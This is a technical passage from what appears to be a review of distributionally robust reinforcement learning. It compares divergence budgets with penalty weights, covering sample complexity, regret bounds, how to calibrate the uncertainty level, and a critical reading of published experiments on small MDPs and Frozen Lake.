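| 20 | 490 | 14,100 |
| 10 | 1,180 | 9,810 |
| 1 | 64,400 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 247,500 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 9,900 | 1 |

The smallest entries assume that the sample already contains some bad outcomes. Seeing one at all, with 99% confidence, takes 459 draws.

For a fixed nominal probability, the amount of data needed rises to a peak and then falls as $\lambda$ varies. Under $\chi^2$, the peak comes where the adversary is about to remove the good outcome, and under KL it comes where the two outcomes have similar worst-case probabilities. A bound over all problems must cover the least favourable nominal probability at each $\lambda$. Under $\chi^2$, with a gap $B$ between the two outcomes, that probability is about $2\lambda/B$, and the data requirement is roughly $B^3/(8\lambda\varepsilon^2)$. Since $B$ can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the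 hardest penalised problems need more data than the ordinary rate when $\lambda$ is well below 1. Yang's lower bound decreases in that range because it is weak there.

### Learning from recorded data

With a fixed dataset, a learner cannot collect the transitions it lacks, so success depends on what the data cover. Ordinary offline learning can succeed if the data cover what a good policy does in the training environment. Robust learning also needs data from the states to which the adversary can drive that policy. For example, a log from a robot that almost never slipped may cover its normal route completely but contain nothing about recovering from a slip.

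Theorists often summarise coverage by $C_{\rm cov}$, the largest ratio of how often a state–action pair occurs under some relevant policy and kernel to how often it occurs in the data. The number of samples needed typically grows in proportion to $C_{\rm cov}$, which is infinite if a relevant pair is missing from the data.

The 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues uses the share $\nu_{\min}$ of the rarest pair in the data. For a TV budget, its upper bound in the notation used here is

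$$\frac{S(1+\rho)^2}{\nu_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

When every state-action pair has the same amount of data, $1/\nu_{\min}=SA$, and the rate matches the paper's bound for a simulator. The factor $1/\rho^2$ is an artefact, because the problem reduces to ordinary learning as the budget shrinks to zero. The paper's bounds also contain an extra factor of $A$ or $A^2$ when the actions in a state share a budget. Yang's group attributes this factor to a proof that has to cover all randomised policies at once. The more recent work on average reward obtains the same rate for shared and separate budgets, so this factor may also be an artefact.

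For the KL penalty, the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues prove for RFZI contains a factor that is exponential in $1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))$. This factor comes from taking the logarithm of the fitted $Z$, which magnifies a small error by about $1/Z$, and $Z$ can be as small as $e^{-1/(\lambda(1-\gamma))}$.

Every algorithm needs exponentially many samples on at least one problem. Let $B=1/(1-\gamma)$, and consider an action that leads either to a state with value $B$ or to a bad state with value 0. In one version of the problem, the bad state never occurs, and the penalised value is $B$. In the other, it occurs with probability $e^{-B/\lambda}$, and the penalised value is about $B-0.69\lambda$. A second action always leads to a state whose value is halfway between these two penalised values, so the best action depends on which version is true. The versions look identical until the bad state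 appears in the data, which takes about $e^{B/\lambda}$ samples. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=5$, that is about 485 million samples, and choosing the wrong action lowers the penalised value by about 1.7.

This argument doesn't show that the exponent in Zhang's bound is the best possible, and it relies on extremely rare transitions. If every positive nominal probability is at least $p$, a factor of order $1/p$ can replace the exponential one. Similarly, for KL budgets, an early bound by Zhou and colleagues was exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$, and Yang's 2022 paper replaced it with one proportional to $1/p^2$.

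Panaganti and colleagues' guarantee for RPQ covers general function classes. The error scales as $1/\sqrt N$ times a factor that grows with the coverage number. HyTQ's weaker coverage requirement, described in the previous section, depends on the TV penalty and the fail-state.

Tang and colleagues' bound for R2PVI depends on the number of hidden factors instead of the number of states. It sums, over the steps, how poorly the data determine each factor along the path of the best robust policy under the least favourable kernel. The bound considers only kernels whose penalty the adversary could recover. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks this set, so the data need to cover fewer situations. The KL version has a factor exponential in $H/\lambda$, where $H$ is the number of steps, for the same reason that RFZI's bound has an exponential factor.

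### Learning while acting in the training environment

An online learner collects data only by acting in the nominal environment. The dynamics of that environment limit how often the learner can reach a given state, even if the policy could visit that state constantly under the adversary's dynamics.

A robot moves along a corridor with 100 doors. At each door, it has an even chance of continuing or of leaving for a safe room that gives a total reward of 2. If it gets through every door, it must press one of two buttons, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. In training, the robot reaches the buttons with probability $2^{-100}$, so it has almost no chance of learning which button is better. Under a $\chi^2$ budget of 1, the adversary can make the robot certain to continue at every door, so its return depends entirely on which button it presses.

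He and colleagues measure this difficulty with the supremal visitation ratio,

$$C_{\rm vr}=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q^\pi_h(s)}{d^\pi_h(s)},$$

where $d^\pi_h(s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ at step $h$ in the training environment, and $q^\pi_h(s)$ is the same probability under the worst-case kernel for $\pi$. The ratio is 1 without an adversary. In the corridor with a $\chi^2$ budget of 1, it is at least $2^{100}$.

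The performance measure is regret, the sum over $K$ episodes of the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the policy in use. If regret grows like $c\sqrt K$, the average gap falls below $\varepsilon$ after about $(c/\varepsilon)^2$ episodes. The table gives $c$ for He's algorithm, ORBIT, omitting a common factor of $\sqrt{C_{\rm vr}A}$. In the KL row, $p$ is again a lower bound on the positive nominal probabilities.

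| Divergence | Budget $\rho$ | Penalty $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| TV | $S^{3/2}H^2$ | $SH^2$ |
| $\chi^2$ | $(1+\sqrt\rho)\,S^{3/2}H^2$ | $(1+H/\lambda)\,S^{3/2}H^2$ |
| KL | $\Big(1+\dfrac{H\sqrt S}{\rho p}\Big)S^{1/2}H$ | $\big(1+\lambda e^{H/\lambda}\sqrt S\big)S^{1/2}H$ |

He's group also proves that each of the six combinations includes a problem on which every algorithm's regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C_{\rm vr}K}$. This settles how regret depends on the ratio and the number of episodes. In their hard constrained problems, mentioned earlier, the ratio is $2^{2A}$ and the regret is at least of order $2^A\sqrt K$. They also varied the ratio in a toy problem with three steps, six states and ten actions. As the important state became harder to reach in training, the policy learned in a fixed number of episodes fell further behind the optimum.

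A TV budget with a fail-state is the exception, because rare states then stay rare. The 2025 paper by Ghosh and colleagues lists a regret bound of $\sqrt{\min\{H,1/\rho\}H^2SAK}$ from earlier work under a similar condition. This bound falls as $\rho$ grows beyond $1/H$, as does the amount of data TV needs with a simulator.

### A bound without the visitation ratio

The same 2025 paper presents an algorithm called RVI-$f$, or $f$-ORVIT, and drops the assumption on the visitation ratio altogether. It gives these regret bounds for budgets:

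$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK}\ \text{ for }\chi^2,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{H^4e^{2H^2}SAK}{p\,\rho^2}}\ \text{ for KL.}$$

The $\chi^2$ bound cannot be correct as stated, because it contradicts both He's lower bound and the corridor example. After $2^{90}$ episodes, the probability that the robot has ever reached the buttons is still less than one in a thousand. By guessing, it loses an average of 0.5 per episode, or about $6\times10^{26}$ in total. With $H=102$, about 104 states, two actions and $\rho=1$, the formula gives a total loss of less than $10^{19}$, and logarithmic factors are too small to account for the difference.

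The corridor is consistent with the KL bound, since $e^{2H^2}$ is far larger than $2^{100}$. Because the bound permits an exponential amount of data, it does not guarantee that a practical amount will be enough for long tasks. In Ghosh's experiments on a gambling game and a frozen-lake grid, RVI-$f$ had lower regret than ORBIT under both divergences, but these results do not establish that it works well on all tasks.

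Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, emphasise the related condition that the adversary should use only next states the nominal model allows, because an online learner can never observe the others. This condition is necessary in general but not sufficient, since the corridor also satisfies it.

### Comparing the two forms at matched parameters

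Several apparent differences between budgets and penalties come from the proofs. In He's table, the penalised TV bound is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt S$. He and colleagues explain that the budget's dual contains a search over one variable, so their proof has to control the error at every point of a fine grid. No lower bound confirms that the extra factor is necessary. Even when the visitation ratio is 1, the constrained TV bound is $S\sqrt H$ times larger than the best ordinary algorithms' regret of $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, so its dependence on $S$ is a poor guide to the true requirement.

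The $\chi^2$ penalty seems to be worse than the budget by a factor of $H$ when $\lambda$ and $\rho$ are held fixed as the task gets longer. He's group attributes this factor to the penalty's deduction, which contains the variance instead of the standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\lambda$ is instead chosen so that both formulations give the same worst-case kernel in a single step, then $\lambda=\sigma/(2\sqrt\rho)$ and $H/\lambda$ becomes $2\sqrt\rho\,H/\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is near its maximum of $H/2$, this is about $4\sqrt\rho$, which doesn't grow with $H$, so the extra factor disappears.

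Matching the two forms by kernel makes them equally sensitive to sampling error in a single step. The constrained value is the maximum of $R_\lambda(V)-\lambda\rho$ over $\lambda$. A small change in $\lambda$ has no first-order effect at the maximum, so a small error in $P_0$ shifts both values by the same amount. At the platform edge with $\lambda=5$ and $\rho=0.09$, overestimating the slip probability by 0.01 lowers both robust values by about 0.14 and the ordinary value by 0.10. Both forms therefore need about twice as many samples as ordinary estimation. With $\rho=0.0225$, which matches $\lambda=5$ by value, the constrained form needs only 1.44 times as many as ordinary estimation.

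One difference over many steps is real. For a deterministic policy in a task of $H$ steps, the worst-case kernel under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of a whole trajectory by

$$e^{(V-X)/\lambda},$$

where $V$ is the penalised value at the start and $X$ is the trajectory's total reward. The factors from the individual steps cancel to leave this expression. Since $V$ is at most $H$ and $X$ is at least zero, no state can become more than $e^{H/\lambda}$ times as likely as in training. In the corridor, no return exceeds 2, so with $\lambda=1$ the adversary makes the buttons at most 7.4 times as likely. They remain irrelevant, and the robot loses almost nothing by not knowing which one to press. A KL budget of $\log2\approx0.69$ at every door makes the buttons certain.

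## Choosing the budget or the penalty weight

Every guarantee so far depends on a number the designer must choose. At the platform edge, a $\chi^2$ budget of 0.09 covers slip rates up to 0.19. A KL penalty with $\lambda=5$ means the adversary doubles the odds of a next state relative to one worth 3.5 more. Only the penalty weight depends on the units of reward, so if the company starts scoring deliveries in cents instead of dollars, $\lambda$ must become 500.

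Some deep reinforcement learning programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread. It is easy to overlook that a fixed $\lambda$ then gives a different adversary as training proceeds. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward does not change the adversary, which depends only on differences in value.

### A budget from recorded data

Suppose a log contains $N$ visits to a state–action pair with $m$ possible next states, and the observed frequencies serve as $P_0$. Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the budget so that the ambiguity set is a confidence region for the true probabilities. For large $N$ and a smooth $f$, the quantity $2N\,D_f(P\,\|\,P_0)/f''(1)$, with $P$ the true distribution, approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. This is a standard distribution in statistics, not the $\chi^2$ divergence. The budget for confidence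 level $1-\alpha$ is therefore

$$\rho=\frac{f''(1)}{2N}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where $\chi^2_{m-1,1-\alpha}$ is the value that the chi-squared variable stays below with probability $1-\alpha$. The edge has two outcomes, so $m-1=1$ and the 95% value is 3.84. Under the $\chi^2$ divergence $f''(1)=2$, which gives $\rho=3.84/N$. If one crossing in ten ended in a slip, the budgets are:

| Crossings | Budget $\rho$ | Highest slip rate | Value of the edge | Choice |
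|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.183 | 8.17 | ramp |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.159 | 8.41 | ramp |
| 200 | 0.019 | 0.142 | 8.58 | edge |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.119 | 8.81 | edge |

Under KL, $f''(1)=1$, so the budgets are half as large and allow similar slip rates. The formula doesn't apply to TV because its $f$ has a kink at 1.

The confidence level is only approximate, and it can be badly wrong for rare events. If the true slip rate is 0.1, 20 crossings produce no slips 12% of the time. A KL or $\chi^2$ adversary then can't add the slip, so a nominal 95% region excludes the true distribution at least 12% of the time. Ben-Tal and colleagues give a correction that matches the mean and variance of the chi-squared distribution more closely in small samples, but no correction to $\rho$ can add an outcome that was never observed.

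The confidence level also applies to only one state–action pair. To cover 1,000 pairs together with 95% confidence, the simplest method is to divide the 5% error probability equally among them, which raises 3.84 to about 16.4.

The usual complaint about such regions, however, is that they are too large. If the log contained ten distinct next states instead of two, the chi-squared value would rise to 16.9 and the budget for 100 crossings to 0.169. With the same mean and standard deviation, the edge would then be worth only 7.77. But the designer needs protection only against errors that lower the average value. The standard error of that average is $\sigma/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the next-state values. It doesn't depend on the number of next states. A one-sided 95% bound deducts $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt N$, the same as a $\chi^2$ budget of $2.71/N$. For 100 crossings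 that budget is 0.027, so the edge is worth 8.51 and the robot takes it.

In 2019, Marek Petrik and Reazul Hasan Russel made the general objection that an ambiguity set can support a guarantee on the return without being a confidence region for the probabilities. Their Bayesian method combines prior knowledge with the data and optimises both the size and the position of the set. The one-sided calculation above is simpler than their problem because it treats the next-state values as known, whereas in a real MDP these values depend on other estimated probabilities and on the policy.

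Prior knowledge can also shrink a confidence region directly. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that if a model with $d$ unknown parameters generates the probabilities, $d$ can replace $m-1$ in the formula. For instance, if a single friction coefficient determines the probabilities of all ten next states, the budget falls from 0.169 back to 0.038.

In their numerical test, a shop orders 12 items before it knows the demand. They compared robust orders with orders based directly on the observed frequencies, for samples of 10 to 1,000, and evaluated both on 10,000 alternative demand distributions. When the goal was total profit, the robust orders earned less on average in small samples and about the same in large ones. When the goal was the profit on the worst item, the robust orders earned more on average and avoided substantial losses. About 95% of the alternatives lay inside a confidence region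 around the data, so the test shows protection against sampling error in an environment that stays the same.

### Sampling error and a changed environment

A budget from the formula shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This is appropriate for sampling error, but not for the error from a simulator with the wrong friction, which more simulated crossings can't reduce. After a million simulated crossings the $\chi^2$ budget is 0.000004, but if the real floor causes a slip one time in five, its divergence from the simulator is 0.111.

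In *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) treat the radius as a chosen parameter and account for the fitted model's error separately in their error bounds. They don't claim that the uncertainty set around a fitted model contains the true nominal kernel.

To set a budget for a changed environment, the designer needs evidence about the change. Slip rates from several real warehouses would be best. Without them, the designer can vary the simulator's friction over a plausible range and compute the divergence of each resulting kernel from $P_0$. If the highest slip rate is 0.2, the $\chi^2$ budget at the edge must be at least 0.111. A single $\rho$ must be at least as large as the largest divergence at any state–action pair, so the calculation has to cover the other pairs too.

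Both kinds of error can occur together. Suppose $P_0$ comes from 100 crossings of an old warehouse, with 10 slips, and the designer expects the new floor to add up to 0.1 to the slip rate. The old rate could be 0.159, so the new one could be 0.259, which requires a $\chi^2$ budget of 0.28. The separate budgets for the two errors, 0.038 and 0.111, add up to only 0.149. The divergence grows with the square of the shift, so the designer should add the square roots of the budgets and square the sum.

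### A penalty weight from detection errors

A penalty weight does not correspond directly to a confidence level. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003), in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, calibrate it through the worst-case model it produces. Guarding against that model is reasonable if the available data could not easily distinguish it from the nominal one; otherwise, the adversary is implausibly strong.

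They imagine a statistician who considers both models equally likely beforehand, sees $N$ observations and picks the model with the higher likelihood. The detection-error probability is the average chance of picking the wrong one:

$$\frac12\Pr(\text{pick worst case}\mid\text{nominal is true})+\frac12\Pr(\text{pick nominal}\mid\text{worst case is true}).$$

The detection error probability is close to 0.5 when the data barely distinguish the nominal kernel from the worst-case one, and close to zero when they distinguish the two almost perfectly. The designer tries several values of $\lambda$, finds the worst-case kernel for each, and keeps one that gives an acceptable error probability, say 10%.

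At the edge under KL, the statistician only has to count slips. With 100 crossings and $\lambda=20$, the worst-case slip rate is 0.155, and 13 or more slips favour the worst-case model. The nominal model produces 13 or more slips 19.8% of the time, and the worst-case model produces 12 or fewer 20.8% of the time, so the detection-error probability is the average of the two, 20.3%.

| $\lambda$ | Worst-case slip rate | Detection error, 100 crossings | Chernoff bound |
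|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.119 | 0.378 | 0.476 |
| 20 | 0.155 | 0.203 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.232 | 0.035 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.00001 | 0.00007 |

A target of 10% corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 13.5. The edge is then worth 8.59, so the robot takes it. The weight of 5 from earlier examples looks extreme, because it corresponds to a slip rate of 0.451, which 100 crossings would almost certainly have revealed.

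The last column gives an upper bound that Anderson and colleagues use because exact errors are difficult to compute for general Markov processes. For independent observations with a finite number of outcomes, one version of it is

$$\frac12\Big(\sum_{s'}\sqrt{P_0(s')\,P^*(s')}\Big)^N,$$

where $P^*$ is the worst-case distribution. The bound can be well above the true error. A designer who aims for 10% on the bound ends up near $\lambda=10$, where the true error is 3.5%, and so faces a stronger adversary than intended. Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, gives a simple way to compute exact errors for a class of economic models with independent Gaussian shocks. In most MDPs, simulation is the practical alternative: generate many trajectories from each kernel and count how often the likelihoods favour the wrong one.

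As $N$ grows, the same worst case becomes easier to detect, so a fixed target requires a weaker adversary. In the continuous-time model of Anderson and colleagues, doubling $\lambda$ halves the distortion at a given value function and cuts the detection rate to a quarter, so reaching the same bound takes four times as much data. At a fixed target, $\lambda$ therefore grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, and the implied divergence shrinks like $1/N$, as the confidence-region budget does.

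Detection errors, like confidence regions, help set the budget only when the data come from the environment in which the agent will act. The decision maker in the economic model has data from its own economy, but a robot trained in a simulator has only simulated data, and the number of simulated crossings doesn't indicate how far the real floor may differ from the simulated one. The calculation is useful for the robot if $N$ counts real crossings. The designer must still choose the target error, and the theory gives no reason to prefer 10%.

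### Tuning by experiment

Many designers skip these calculations and treat $\rho$ or $\lambda$ as a setting to tune. They train a policy for each candidate value, test it in simulators with altered dynamics and keep the value with the best average or worst-case result. This measures the return directly, but the chosen value depends on which test environments the designer picks. A robot tuned on slippery floors may still fail on ramps of a different slope. The final policy also needs a test on alterations not used in tuning, or its score will be too optimistic.

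Another approach adjusts the weight during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) requires the policy's worst-case return to exceed a threshold. The weight on the robustness term rises when the return is below the threshold and falls when it is above. In one version, the threshold is the previous policy's worst-case return, so robustness should improve with each update.

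Their adversary changes what the robot observes, within a fixed distance of the true state, and leaves the transition probabilities alone. Increasing their weight makes the policy more robust, which is the opposite of increasing $\lambda$. The method therefore provides no evidence about robust MDPs with altered dynamics, although a similar update exists for them. Given a lifetime budget $B$, the designer can solve the penalised problem, measure the discounted divergence that the adversary uses, and raise $\lambda$ if that divergence is above $B$ or lower $\lambda$ if it is below. The designer then has to choose $B$ instead of $\lambda$.

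### How closely the returns agree

Few studies directly compare budgets with penalties under changed dynamics, and those that do use small environments. Tang and colleagues used a task with five states, 16 actions and three steps. From the starting state, the agent can reach a goal with reward 1, a fail-state with reward 0 or an intermediate state. They trained on a dataset of size 100, collected with random actions, then altered the transitions out of the starting state by increasing amounts.

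The ordinary method, PEVI, did better under small changes to the environment, and the penalised method, R2PVI, did better under large ones. Policies with a smaller $\lambda$ were more robust. The group then fixed one altered environment and varied $\lambda$ for R2PVI and $\rho$ for DRPVI, which uses a TV budget. The average rewards covered about the same range, and the two parameters had opposite effects. The group concludes that $\lambda$ plays a role similar to $1/\rho$. The experiment confirms the direction of the relationship but doesn't test whether it is reciprocal.

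Tang and colleagues also write that the two frameworks yield "equivalent robust policies" for suitable parameters. But they measured average reward, and policies that behave quite differently can earn the same average reward.

An experiment by He and colleagues shows how this can happen. Their simulated task has five states, three steps and actions numbered 0 to 4. Higher-numbered actions give a slightly larger immediate reward, but in the starting state they lower the chance of reaching a state with a reward of 1 per step. The test environments shift a fraction $q$ of that chance to a state with no reward. The researchers trained for 1,000 episodes and tested $q$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with 500 runs per environment. They repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

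They report that constrained and penalised policies performed similarly, and that all the robust policies beat the non-robust one once $q$ exceeded 0.6. The published probabilities are simple enough to calculate the expected returns exactly. After the first step, action 4 is always best, so the policies differ only in their first action:

| Fraction diverted, $q$ | First action 0 (best if $q=0$) | First action 4 |
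|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.112 | 0.624 |
| 0.3 | 0.812 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 | 0.512 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.112 | 0.424 |

The returns cross at $q=0.61$, consistent with the experiment. At that point, two policies with opposite first actions both earn 0.50, so comparing returns would make them look equivalent.

He and colleagues used these parameters in the simulated task and in Frozen Lake, a harder test:

| | TV | KL | $\chi^2$ |
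|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated task, $\rho$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Simulated task, $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Frozen Lake, $\rho$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Frozen Lake, $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

An exact solution of the simulated task gives action 4 as the best first action under all six settings, so the optimal policies coincide. However, the task was unlikely to produce different policies, because its transition probabilities and rewards change linearly with the action number, which makes one of the two extreme actions optimal under both forms. Under TV, every budget above about 0.36 gives the same policy as every penalty weight below 0.78. Agreement over such wide ranges doesn't show that a designer could convert one parameter into the other.

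The American put option that Tang and colleagues used is a more demanding test, because their linear model doesn't describe it exactly. The price rises with probability 0.5 in training, and a different probability at deployment changes all 20 steps. An increase to 0.6, which hurts the holder of an option to sell, has a divergence of 0.1 under TV, 0.020 under KL and 0.04 under $\chi^2$. They report that R2PVI matched DRPVI for appropriate parameters. However, the option adds little evidence about returns, because the plot they cite is captioned as showing results for the five-state task, and the plots for the option itself show only running times.

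In Frozen Lake, an agent has 25 steps to cross a grid of ice with holes. It earns a reward of 1 only if it is at the goal at the end. During training it moves as intended with probability 0.9 and slides to each side with probability 0.05. In the tests by He and colleagues, the environment reverses the chosen action with a probability between 0 and 0.3. They tuned the parameters on a grid from 0.001 to 1, although four of the six final values in the table above are not on the grid they list. The robust policies beat their non-robust counterparts in most cases.

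These results are hard to attribute to the robust objectives. On open ice, the agent never moves backwards in training, so reversing an action adds a transition that has zero probability under $P_0$, and the KL and $\chi^2$ guarantees no longer apply. A TV budget can cover the change. Reversing actions with probability $p$ gives a TV divergence of $0.9p$, so $\rho=0.15$ covers reversal probabilities up to about 0.17, roughly half of the tested range.

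The TV penalty has a different problem in this task, which is that it doesn't change the optimal policy. A hole is worth 0, so the penalised update caps every next-state value at $\lambda$. The only reward is 1 for being at the goal at the end. If $\lambda\le1$, the cap reduces that reward to $\lambda$, so no earlier state is worth more than $\lambda$ and the cap has no further effect. Every earlier penalised value is therefore $\lambda$ times the ordinary value, and the optimal policy is the non-robust one. If $\lambda>1$, the cap has no effect at all. If the penalised TV policy did better than the baseline, the cause must be in the learning process, for instance in exploration. This is plausible because the penalised TV run in the paper used an exploration bonus three times as large as the baseline's, while its values were only a tenth as large.
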